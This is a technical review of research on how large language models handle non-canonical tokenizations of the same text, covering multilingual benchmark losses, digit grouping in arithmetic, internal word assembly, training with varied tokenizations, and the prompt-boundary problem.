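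Zheng and colleagues point out that the models rank in the same order by retention as by canonical accuracy, and suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. Three models are weak evidence for this, because the two rankings would match one time in six even if retention had nothing to do with accuracy.

The loss grows as the pieces get smaller. When Zheng and colleagues grouped their BPE-dropout results by length ratio, retention generally fell as the ratio rose, and the trend in the task average was statistically significant (p = 0.003). *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) is consistent with this decline, since it found that models rebuild whole words internally from the fragments and generally have more difficulty with longer tokens.

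### Twenty-seven languages

English is an easy case because it makes up a large share of both the vocabulary and the training text. Outside English, Zheng and colleagues tested only Qwen, on two Chinese benchmarks, where character-level tokenization lowered its scores by 3.6 and 2.0 points.

Ghosh and Jyothi ran a much broader test in 27 languages, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They retokenized the whole question, including the instruction and answer options, but not the system prompt or special tokens. They averaged the results for random tokenization over five seeds. The table shows the relative drop from the canonical score, first for random and then for character-level tokenization.

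| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics, short answer) | 27.5%, 48.7% | 19.9%, 21.9% | 7.9%, 17.6% |
| MLQA (finding an answer in a passage) | 24.4%, 41.4% | 12.0%, 13.6% | 14.7%, 15.7% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (4 options) | 20.4%, 35.0% | 9.0%, 13.7% | 9.8%, 18.7% |
| Multi-ARC (4 options) | 24.3%, 41.2% | 8.5%, 16.0% | 9.9%, 26.7% |
| Multi-HellaSwag (4 options) | 25.8%, 43.8% | 12.2%, 21.1% | 10.0%, 27.3% |
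| Belebele (reading, 4 options) | 20.2%, 35.6% | 6.7%, 10.4% | 7.4%, 19.6% |
| Average | 23.8%, 41.0% | 11.4%, 16.1% | 9.9%, 20.9% |

These results suggest that robustness does not depend only on how strong a model is. Llama and Qwen3 have nearly the same average canonical score, 63.9 and 64.7, yet Llama loses more than twice as much. Gemma has the highest canonical score but loses more than Qwen3 when the text is split into single characters.

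In this study too, accuracy on Multi-ARC generally fell as the length ratio rose, and it fell fastest for Llama. Accuracy fell less in English than in most other languages, and Qwen3's English accuracy stayed near its canonical level over the whole range. Gemma's accuracy in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque fell steeply at the highest ratios.

### Fragmentation

Ghosh and Jyothi connect the differences between languages to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenization. When a vocabulary has few tokens for a language, the tokenizer splits that language's words into many pieces.

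A logistic regression on the Multi-ARC questions predicts whether a model answers a question correctly under a non-canonical tokenization. Its inputs are whether the model answered correctly under the canonical tokenization and how fragmented that tokenization is, measured in tokens per word. For English, the coefficient of fragmentation is −1.11 (p = 0.021), so each extra token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−1.11, or about 0.33. The factors for the other languages are 0.38 for Chinese, 0.86 for Italian and 0.87 for Basque.

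The regression compares questions within one language, so it can't show that more fragmented languages lose more. Languages with little training text also tend to be the most fragmented, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they have not separated the two causes.

A model can also look robust because its standard tokenization is already extremely fragmented. Ghosh and Jyothi left Tamil, Bengali and seven other languages out of their main analysis because Qwen3 already splits them almost into characters. A Gujarati sentence has on average only about 13 possible tokenizations under Qwen3's vocabulary, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. On Multi-ARC, Qwen3's average score over seven of these languages falls by about 9% under both random and character-level tokenization, a small loss partly because the tokenization could change so little. Gemma's average falls by 14% under random tokenization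 and 24% under character-level tokenization.

### Are longer inputs the real problem?

A random tokenization is usually much longer than the canonical one, so models could perform worse because of the extra length rather than the unfamiliar boundaries. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this on Multi-ARC with non-canonical tokenizations of nearly the canonical length and concluded that the performance gap "largely persists".

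Their own numbers support a weaker conclusion. At length ratios between 1.00 and 1.05, the average loss over the 24 languages they list is 2.8 points. The canonical scores suggest that the model was Qwen3-8B, which lost about 6.5 points under unrestricted random tokenization. More than half of the gap therefore disappears. The rest is uneven:

| Language | Canonical | Length ratio 1.00 to 1.05 | Change |
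|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 | −0.1 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 | −0.2 |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 | +0.4 |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 | −1.5 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 | −5.3 |
| Nepali | 57.6 | 50.8 | −6.8 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 | −7.8 |

Twelve of the languages also have results for tokenizations slightly shorter than the canonical one, with an average loss of about 4 points. But only some questions have such tokenizations, so these scores are hard to compare with a canonical score over the full set of questions.

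Token boundaries matter in some languages, since accuracy in Hungarian falls by almost 8 points with hardly any extra tokens. But the control can't isolate the effect of length, because a tokenization of nearly canonical length usually keeps most of the canonical tokens and so has fewer unfamiliar boundaries as well as fewer extra tokens. A cleaner test would also lengthen the canonical input with harmless filler and measure the effect on accuracy.

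### A test without written answers

A model could understand a question and still fail to answer in the required format. To examine understanding more directly, Ghosh and Jyothi ran a sentence-retrieval test on FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. They represented each sentence by the model's final internal state at the sentence's last token, which is a list of numbers. They then found the sentence in another language with the most similar list, measured by the angle between the two, and counted how often it was the correct translation.

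Canonical tokenization gave the best retrieval for all three models. Qwen3 was the least sensitive to non-canonical tokenization, and Gemma did worst overall. Thai was the most sensitive language, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were fairly stable. Widely used European languages had the largest drops, though they also had the highest accuracy and therefore more to lose. On the benchmarks, by contrast, these languages held up best.

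The retrieval test shows that the damage isn't confined to answer formats, but it may overstate how large the damage is. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far retokenizing a prompt shifts the model's internal state at the last token. As OLMo-2-7B trained, the average shift shrank in the earlier layers they plotted and grew in the final one. A retrieval test based on the final layer therefore compares tokenizations where their internal states differ most. The same test on a middle layer might show much less damage.

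### Comparing the two studies

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and four of Zheng and colleagues' English benchmarks have close multilingual counterparts in Ghosh and Jyothi's work. The table compares the relative drops.

| Benchmark pair | Random: English | Random: 27 languages | Characters: English | Characters: 27 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C and Multi-ARC | 18.5% | 24.3% | 29.4% | 41.2% |
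| HellaSwag and Multi-HellaSwag | 20.7% | 25.8% | 34.1% | 43.8% |
| MMLU and Global-MMLU-Lite | 17.0% | 20.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| GSM8K and MGSM | 14.3% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 48.7% |

The random columns mix the effect of language with that of sampling, because only Ghosh and Jyothi include tokens that straddle a canonical boundary. The character columns avoid this problem, since a text has only one character-level tokenization. The loss there is still larger across the 27 languages in three of the four pairs, so the sampling method can't be the main reason for the larger loss. But the questions and prompts also differ, and the MMLU pair shows no difference.

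Studies disagree about which type of question non-canonical tokenization affects more. Zheng and colleagues find that, in English, all three models retain more of their performance on short-answer questions than on multiple choice. They suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own recent output, which is normally in canonical tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi, however, find that short-answer tasks are more sensitive.

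Guessing may explain much of the disagreement. Subtracting 25 points from each four-option score, before and after the change of tokenization, leaves only the accuracy above guessing. Applied to the averages that Ghosh and Jyothi report for random tokenization, this gives:

| Model | Short-answer drop | Multiple-choice drop | Multiple-choice drop above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0% | 22.7% | 35.7% |
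| Qwen3-8B | 16.0% | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 13.9% |

After the correction, performance drops more on multiple-choice tasks than on short-answer tasks for Llama and Gemma, and the drops are similar for Qwen3. The same correction would strengthen the English result, where multiple choice already had the larger drop. The correction is rough because a confused model may give no valid option instead of guessing. The multilingual study also has only two short-answer tasks. Still, the correction removes most of the evidence that short answers are more fragile.

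### When another split helps

The canonical tokenization is not always the best one for the task. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which they expected another split to help, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Alternative tokenization | Canonical accuracy | Alternative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell a given acronym | Characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
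| Choose the right description of a piece of code | Characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Three-digit groups from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first two gains make intuitive sense. A model that receives "strawberry" as ten single letters can count the r's directly, whereas with two or three tokens it must have learned how each is spelled.

The gain on code is more surprising, since describing what a program does isn't really a spelling task. Llama lost accuracy on all 11 multiple-choice benchmarks when the text was split into single characters. Chance can't explain the 14-point gain on code over 4,800 questions, but the reason for it is unclear. Character-level text doesn't reliably help with spelling either. It lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, a benchmark of operations on letters, words and sentences, though the word and sentence tasks could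 hide a gain on letters.

### Why the grouping of digits matters

The tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, like Llama-3.1's. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) studied how this grouping affects addition in the two OpenAI models. OpenAI's interface accepts only text, so they could not choose the tokens directly. Instead, they wrote the numbers with commas, which forces the tokenizer to group the digits from the right but also changes the string itself.

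One of their examples is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The two groupings are:

| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the corresponding tokens of the two numbers, plus any carry. In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, for example, 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11.

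When the digits are grouped from the left, the sum of each pair of tokens no longer lines up with a token in the answer. The first pair gives 830 + 352 = 1182, which becomes 1183 with the carry from the second pair. The first answer token is 118, and the 3 moves into the next token. The second pair gives 208 + 945 = 1153. Its leading 1 is the carry, its 15 follows the 3 to make the token 315, and its last 3 starts the token 36. To write 315, the model has to combine one digit from the first sum with two from the second.

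On 90 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, using commas to group the digits from the right raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Each prompt included eight solved examples. Two checks support the explanation that the direction of grouping matters. Replacing the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs made little difference, so the models were not just relying on a familiar way of writing numbers. Separators that grouped the digits from the left did not help, so the extra tokens were not the cause.

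The errors are the most convincing evidence. On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 with left grouping got only 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both numbers. In nearly all the failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first digit of the second token, like the 3 in 315.

GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of the addition problems whose answer had as many digits as one of the two numbers, even with digits grouped from the left. By design, two thirds of those problems add numbers of different lengths, so the two numbers' digit groups don't line up. Accuracy seems to depend most on whether the answer's digit groups line up with those of the longer number.

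Zheng and colleagues tested the idea by regrouping the digits without changing the text, and accuracy almost doubled. But alignment may not explain their result. They observe that models normally answer in canonical tokens, and Llama's canonical tokens group digits from the left. For a ten-digit answer, that grouping lines up with the canonical question but not the regrouped one, so if alignment were the cause, regrouping should have lowered accuracy. Singh and Strouse did see accuracy fall when they got GPT-3.5 to answer right-grouped questions with left-grouped numbers. Llama may have copied the question's grouping in its answers, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how it split them.

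Singh and Strouse also found a remedy that needs no control over the tokens. When they showed GPT-3.5 examples in which the answer first repeats the problem with commas, it did nearly as well as if the problem had come with commas. The model could evidently convert one grouping of digits into the other, but did so only when it wrote the conversion out.

### Gains on single problems

Even where another split lowers the average, it can help with particular problems. Jain and colleagues measured this on mathematics and programming tasks. They produced up to 151 tokenizations of each question, had the model give its most likely answer to each, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of k tokenizations led to a correct answer. If c of n tokenizations succeed, the chance that a random set of k includes a success is

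1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 10 tokenizations and k = 3, the chance is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, OLMo-2-7B solved more problems as k grew, including some it never solved with ordinary random sampling from the canonical tokenization. Ordinary sampling was still better overall at every k, and it used less compute because non-canonical prompts are usually longer. Using non-canonical tokenizations is therefore a poor replacement for ordinary sampling, but it may be worth trying on problems where ordinary sampling has failed.

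In the same experiment, prompts with typos led to more solved problems than prompts with the correct text in unusual tokens. This does not show that typos are less harmful in general, because the two changes differed in extent. Jain and colleagues put typos only in the written description of each problem, and at most one in each affected token, while the new tokenizations could break up a token completely.

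### Does size help?

Ghosh and Jyothi compared three sizes of Qwen3 under random tokenization. The table gives the relative drop.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MLQA | 14.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | not usable | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Multi-ARC | not usable | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The smallest model often failed to follow the instructions on multiple-choice tasks, so its scores there are of little use. On the other tasks, larger models lose less accuracy when the tokenization is non-canonical, but the improvement is modest. On MGSM, accuracy with canonical tokenization stays between 44% and 46% at all three sizes while the loss from non-canonical tokenization shrinks, so size can improve robustness without improving the canonical score.

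Evidence from related tests is mixed on whether larger models cope better. *TokSuite* (2025) compares models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on unaltered text rose with model size from 78% to 93%, but robustness to altered text hardly changed, apart from a modest improvement on noisy text. *TokDrift* (2025) measures how sensitive models are to rewritten code. The largest models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, were usually less sensitive than smaller ones, and the difference was significant for changes in spacing but not in names. Both tests alter the text itself, so they are only indirect evidence about different tokenizations of the same string.

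The addition results also suggest that size helps, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of those models. Singh and Strouse found a smaller gap between the two digit groupings in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. The gap grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume is smaller than GPT-4.

All the same-string benchmark results above come from open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. No published test of this kind appears to cover a larger model or one released in 2026. Outsiders can't easily run such a test on a commercial model whose interface accepts only text, because the provider's tokenizer turns every input into canonical tokens. Qwen3 and Llama differ so much at the same size that extrapolating from these results to the largest current models would be guesswork.

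## Why do models tolerate unfamiliar splits, and can training extend the tolerance?

The English and multilingual benchmark results above come from instruction-tuned models, and base models behave very differently. When Zheng and colleagues split requests into single characters, the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 replied with misspelt nonsense, while the instruction-tuned versions answered fluently. Instruction tuning normally uses canonical tokens, just as pretraining does, so neither version had been trained on such input. The tolerance must be a side effect of something else that instruction tuning teaches.

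### Fluency arrives with instruction tuning

Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on requests and their answers. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Zheng and colleagues tested the model that each stage produced for OLMo-2 and for Tulu 3, a family of models built on Llama. The requests came from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and they scored the answers in three ways:

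- **Spelling** is the share of words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words.
- **Grammaticality** is 1 minus the number of errors per word that a grammar checker finds. Any answer with a spelling score below 0.5 gets 0, because the checker finds no errors in some kinds of gibberish.
- **Win rate** is how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the answer to one that the model gave to the same request in canonical tokens.

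The base models scored at most 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammaticality. The later models did far better on all three measures, and much of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning alone.

The base models' nonsense was often on topic. One request mentioned hosting guests at home and asked for a recipe, and the reply included "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". The model had evidently identified the topic from the single letters but could not write a normal sentence about it.

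To find out which part of supervised fine-tuning matters, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B several times, changing one thing each time. They then gave each model character-level requests.

| Change to the fine-tuning | Result on character-level requests |
|---|---|
| None | Spelling score 0.786 |
| The model also learns to predict the request, not only the answer | Still robust |
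| The plain words "Question:" and "Answer:" replace the chat template | Still robust |
| Nothing separates the request from the answer | Spelling score 0.070 |
| The chat template separates two halves of one answer, with no request | Spelling score 0.181 |

The special markers of a chat template are therefore unnecessary, since plain labels work as well. But the labels help only once fine-tuning has taught the model that a new kind of text follows them. The base models in the stage comparison also received their requests between "Question:" and "Answer:", but failed. The last row of the table fits this reading too, because the text after the marker continues the text before it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the request and the answer must be separate turns of a conversation, and that a template must mark the change of turn.

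This conclusion rests on one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. The model may also have scored 0.070 simply because, without a marker showing where the request ends, it continued the request instead of answering it.

### An odd split as an apparent misspelling

Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and instruction-tuned models both work out what the fragments mean but treat the text as full of spelling mistakes. A base model has learned to continue a text in the same style, so it adds its own mistakes and its output gradually becomes nonsense, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in clean prose whatever the request looks like.

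They checked this with two tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 common English words. In Word Repeat, the model has to write out a word that it receives split into characters. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so the base model can recover the words that it fails to write fluently about. In the other test, the model has to pick the misspelt word from a pair, such as "farme" in canonical tokens and "farmer" split into characters. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

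Zheng and colleagues describe both results as random, which is right for the base model. But with 500 words, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the instruction-tuned model's 55.8% is 2.6 standard errors above chance. That model probably detects a slight difference between an odd split and a real mistake.

A score near chance may mean that both words look misspelt to the model, as the explanation requires, but it may also mean that neither does or that the model can't do the task. A control with both words in canonical tokens would show whether it can, but Zheng and colleagues report none. Word Repeat is limited too, because a model can pass it by copying the letters one after another without connecting them to the word's meaning, and because the prompt tells the model to correct any typos.

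Alternatively, a base model may predict more single-letter tokens because it has just seen a long run of them. It has had little practice at writing words one letter at a time, so it would make errors like "haviin" even if it processed the request as correctly spelt. Chatzi and colleagues found that models tend to repeat their own unusual splits, which makes this explanation plausible. Two experiments would help to decide between the explanations. One is to give base models canonically tokenized text with many real typos, which should also make their output degenerate if they imitate mistakes. The other is to check whether their bad output consists mostly of single-letter tokens, as it should if they imitate short tokens.

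Both explanations predict that a base model will write normally when the context shows that the answer should look different from the question. Word Repeat provides such a context, with an instruction and a worked example in canonical tokens, and the base model does well on it. But the model only has to write one word, so the result may not hold for a whole paragraph.

### How a model rebuilds a word

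Neither explanation accounts for why a base model can recover a word from fragments. Part of the reason must be that ordinary text already requires it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) gives the example of "Hawaii", which the Llama 2 tokenizer splits into two tokens when capitalized and four when not. A model trained on both forms would predict text better if it connected them, and the same goes for typos.

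These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each layer updates the model's internal state, called the hidden state, at every token position in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions. The feedforward step then transforms the state at each position separately, and other research suggests it partly stores learned facts.

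In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer at which a model combines fragments into a word. They split single-token words at random into two to five pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example) and gave them to the model after 100 tokens of normal context. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. They counted a word as recovered if the closest input vector was that of the original word.

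In Llama-2-7B, recovery became common from about layer 8 and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. The rate fell in later layers, possibly because the state there starts to represent the next word instead of the current one. The model recovered 93.2% of the words in at least one layer. Mistral-7B, Yi-6B and Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern.

With typos instead of splits, the peak was only about 40%. Split words were therefore much easier to recover, which counts against the idea that a model treats an odd split as just another misspelling. The two findings can still both be true. They concern different Llama models, and Kaplan and colleagues split words into a few large pieces, while Zheng and colleagues split them into single letters. A model could also recover the right word internally and still carry a signal that its spelling looked wrong.

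Kaplan and colleagues then examined the two steps separately. In two-token words, the last token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, after which this attention falls by up to 90%. This suggests that the model combines the pieces early and makes little use of them afterwards. The feedforward steps appear to supply the whole word. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they removed the feedforward updates that resembled the complete word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

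A further experiment shows that the model uses the rebuilt word. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split in two | 88% |
| Split in two, random feedforward updates removed | 74% |
| Split in two, updates resembling the country's name removed | 41% |

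A model can't name a country's capital by copying letters, so this is better evidence of understanding than Word Repeat. Because removing any updates does some damage, comparing the last two rows is what isolates the effect of word assembly.

The same process seems to extend to words that have no token of their own. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of such a word, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the correct word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. Tolerance of odd splits therefore probably has gaps, including words that the model can't assemble well even from their canonical pieces.

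Feucht and colleagues found different evidence that models assemble words from tokens. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after several layers. But at the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, as if the model had replaced the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

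This "erasure" is weaker evidence than the removal experiments. The probes may have failed because the information moved into a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to list the units that each model treats as words. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences extracted from Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% from Llama-3-8B. Even for Llama-2-7B, the list included less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. All the words tested were in canonical tokens, so applying the results to artificial splits is an inference.

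Both studies date from 2024 and cover models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The 2026 *Word Recovery* paper is consistent with them, as are measurements by Jain and colleagues, who found that training reduced the effect of retokenization on OLMo-2-7B's early layers but increased it on the final layer. The final layer determines the next token, so one would expect this pattern from a base model that recovers the right words but then writes differently because of how they were split.

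### Training on varied tokenizations

If tolerance depends on learning that different pieces can form the same word, varying the pieces during training should increase it. In 2018, Taku Kudo introduced subword regularization, which samples a new tokenization each time a text appears in training. It works with the Unigram tokenizer, which assigns each token a probability and normally picks the most probable split. BPE-dropout applies the same idea to BPE tokenizers.

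Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) designed StochasTok to also work on existing models. They object that BPE-dropout has to tokenize the text from scratch every time, and that it can produce tokens outside the model's vocabulary because some tokenizers discard intermediate tokens. StochasTok avoids both problems by repeatedly splitting tokens in two. By default, it attempts one split for every ten tokens.

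StochasTok was developed mainly to improve spelling. In the experiments, models with 50 million parameters were pretrained on web text, then fine-tuned using canonical tokens on LangGame, a set of questions such as which of four words contains the most n's. Models that had seen StochasTok splits in pretraining quickly reached almost perfect accuracy. Models pretrained on canonical tokens never did, and BPE-dropout helped only partly. The benefit did not require training a new model, since 2,000 steps with StochasTok were enough after 30,000 steps of ordinary pretraining.

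Sims and colleagues tested tolerance more directly by training four models on multi-digit addition, each with a different way of splitting the numbers, and then testing every model on all four splits. The model trained on single digits was almost perfect on single digits but got nearly every problem wrong on the other three splits. The model trained with StochasTok was almost perfect on all four, including the three it had never seen.

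Sims and colleagues also measured how far apart the hidden states for different splits of a word were at each layer. The states moved closer together from layer to layer with StochasTok but not with canonical training. The second result seems to contradict the word assembly seen in Llama-2-7B. The likely reason is that their models were very small, and a model may need far more parameters and text to learn to assemble words from canonical data alone.

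Steger and colleagues focused on tolerance. With a 50-million-parameter model, they found that using StochasTok in pretraining gave only mild protection if the later fine-tuning was canonical, but using it in fine-tuning too helped a great deal. They then fine-tuned an existing 1-billion-parameter Llama model on LangGame, using 10,000 questions with ten random tokenizations each. Besides StochasTok, they tried Uniform-K, which draws with equal probability from all tokenizations of the whole question at a chosen edit distance. The last column shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they tested the model on uniformly sampled tokenizations.

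| Tokenization in fine-tuning | Splits per canonical token | Canonical accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

Fine-tuning with one split for every two tokens almost eliminated the loss without lowering canonical accuracy. At that rate, the choice of sampler hardly mattered for random tokenizations, but it mattered much more for the worst case. Steger and colleagues used a greedy search that moves between neighbouring tokenizations to find one that makes the model answer wrongly. The search reduced the accuracy of the canonically fine-tuned model from 94% to 6.1%. The model fine-tuned with Uniform-K handled nearly every random split, but its accuracy still fell to 69.6% under the search.

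They support these results with a theorem about a simplified transformer with one layer. It limits how much the output can change, on average over inputs, when an attacker picks the worst tokenization within k edits of the canonical one. The limit is

γ = C√k,

where C depends on the size of the model's weights and on how strongly its attention step reacts to changes in its input. The formula is the same for every training method, so varied tokenization can improve the guarantee only by making C smaller. Steger and colleagues found that it brings the hidden states of neighbouring tokenizations closer together, which suggests a smaller C but does not establish one for a full-sized model.

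Examples in the prompt can also help a little, without any training. Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved questions before the real one. Splitting those examples at random raised accuracy on randomly split LangGame questions from 70.3% to 81.7%. On six standard benchmarks, average accuracy on randomly split questions rose from 65.6% to 67.9%, while accuracy on canonical questions fell from 71.2% to 69.6%, mostly because of a single benchmark. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the model did worse on canonical questions.

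Steger and colleagues recommend varied tokenization for fine-tuning in general, but the evidence is still narrow. Their fine-tuned models were small and answered the same type of question they had trained on, and LangGame's questions are about letters, which smaller tokens reveal directly. DeepSeek used a limited version of the method on a large model, randomly splitting some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training V3, but Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek published no experiment on the effect.

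### Does the training carry over to other questions and languages?

Ghosh and Jyothi tested the method on school science questions and in 27 languages. They fine-tuned on 1,116 English questions from Multi-ARC using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They repeated each question up to 30 times, using either only the canonical tokenization or a mixture of tokenizations. In the mixture, every ten copies included one canonical tokenization, one at the character level, and eight others spread over length ratios from 1 to 3.

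The table gives percent accuracy averaged over all languages, followed by the average relative drop from the canonical score. The scores without fine-tuning match those of Qwen3-8B.

| Training data | Canonical | Random | Characters | Drop, random | Drop, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.54% | 15.96% |
| Canonical, 1 copy | 79.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 8.97% | 16.50% |
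| Canonical, 10 copies | 81.1 | 73.6 | 67.7 | 9.44% | 16.52% |
| Mixture, 10 copies | 81.1 | 73.8 | 68.0 | 9.13% | 16.15% |
| Canonical, 30 copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.41% | 16.49% |
| Mixture, 30 copies | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.64% | 15.55% |

Ghosh and Jyothi call this an effective way to reduce sensitivity to tokenization, but their table doesn't support that for random tokenizations. The best mixture raises accuracy on them by 3 points and canonical accuracy by 3.5, so the relative drop goes from 8.54% to 8.64%. The drop for single characters shrinks by only 0.4 percentage points. The model got better at the questions but depended on the canonical split about as much as before.

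Most of the improvement also comes from repeating the questions rather than varying their tokenization. Training on thirty canonical copies of each question raises accuracy on random tokenizations by 1.9 points, and the mixture adds another 1.1. Accuracy also rises between one canonical copy and ten, and because all ten have the same tokenization, that gain must come from training longer on the same data. Ghosh and Jyothi nevertheless cite it as evidence for showing the model several tokenizations of each question.

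Fine-tuning on canonical copies alone makes the model slightly more dependent on canonical tokens, with a relative drop of 9.41% after 30 copies. The mixture prevents most of this drop, which is its one measurable benefit. Steger and colleagues also found that canonical fine-tuning leaves a model fragile, although the effect here is far smaller.

Several differences could explain why training on varied tokenizations nearly eliminated the loss for Steger and colleagues but left it almost unchanged for Ghosh and Jyothi. Steger and colleagues used about nine times as many training questions, and they tested the model on the same task and language it was trained on. Ghosh and Jyothi started with a model that was already fairly tolerant and trained it only in English. Practice at assembling English words may do little for Hungarian words, whose pieces the model never saw rearranged. Repeating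 Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment with training questions in all 27 languages would show whether English-only training is the obstacle.

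## Why can the last character of a prompt change the continuation?

Given the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 completes the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". If the prompt ends with an extra space, GPT-2 continues with "ills of the world are seen". Vieira and colleagues report that the space cuts the probability of "one" from 0.98 to 5 in 10 million.

This is called the prompt-boundary problem, the partial token problem or tokenization bias. The prompt is in canonical tokens, and the unfamiliar split appears only when the model continues it, whereas in the tests of understanding above the whole question was split into unfamiliar pieces.

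### How the end of a prompt rules out the right token

In GPT-2's training data, "one" after a space is always the single token 530. If a prompt ends with a space, that space becomes its own token, 220, and the only direct way to continue with "one" is token 505, the version without a space. But 505 never follows 220 in canonical text, because the tokenizer would have used 530. GPT-2 has therefore learned that the next word after a lone space is something other than "one".

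The strange continuation "ills" may come from the same regularity. If GPT-2's merges leave the space before "ills" as a separate token, a lone space is evidence that a word like "ills" comes next.

Lundberg and Ribeiro, in *Prompt Boundaries and Token Healing*, describe the same effect in web links. They gave StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, HTML that ended in `http:`. The model added a space and then two slashes, which made the link invalid. Its vocabulary has a token for `://`, so in training the colon in a web address was almost always part of that token. A separate `:` token is therefore evidence that no slashes follow. When the prompt ended in `http`, without the colon, the model wrote a valid link.

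Removing the colon creates a similar problem, because `https` is also a single token. A prompt that ends in `http` makes an `s` unlikely, and none of the five links Lundberg and Ribeiro sampled from that prompt began with `https`. They found that about 70% of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens are prefixes of longer tokens. Most prompts therefore rule out some continuations, though this does harm only if one of them is the right one.

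*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi et al., 2024) shows with a small example that more training does not solve the problem. The text contains only the letters A and B, and the probability of each letter depends only on the letter before it. The vocabulary is `AA`, `A` and `B`, and the tokenizer takes the longest match from the left, so AABAB becomes `[AA, B, A, B]`. The tokenizer uses the token `A` only when the next letter is not A, because otherwise it would take `AA`. In the training data, the token `A` is therefore always followed by `B`.

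Suppose that B really follows A 30% of the time. A perfectly trained model then makes these predictions:

| Prompt | Tokens | True probability that B comes next | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `[A]` | 30% | 100% |
| AA | `[AA]` | 30% | 30% |
| AAA | `[AA, A]` | 30% | 100% |
| AAAA | `[AA, AA]` | 30% | 30% |

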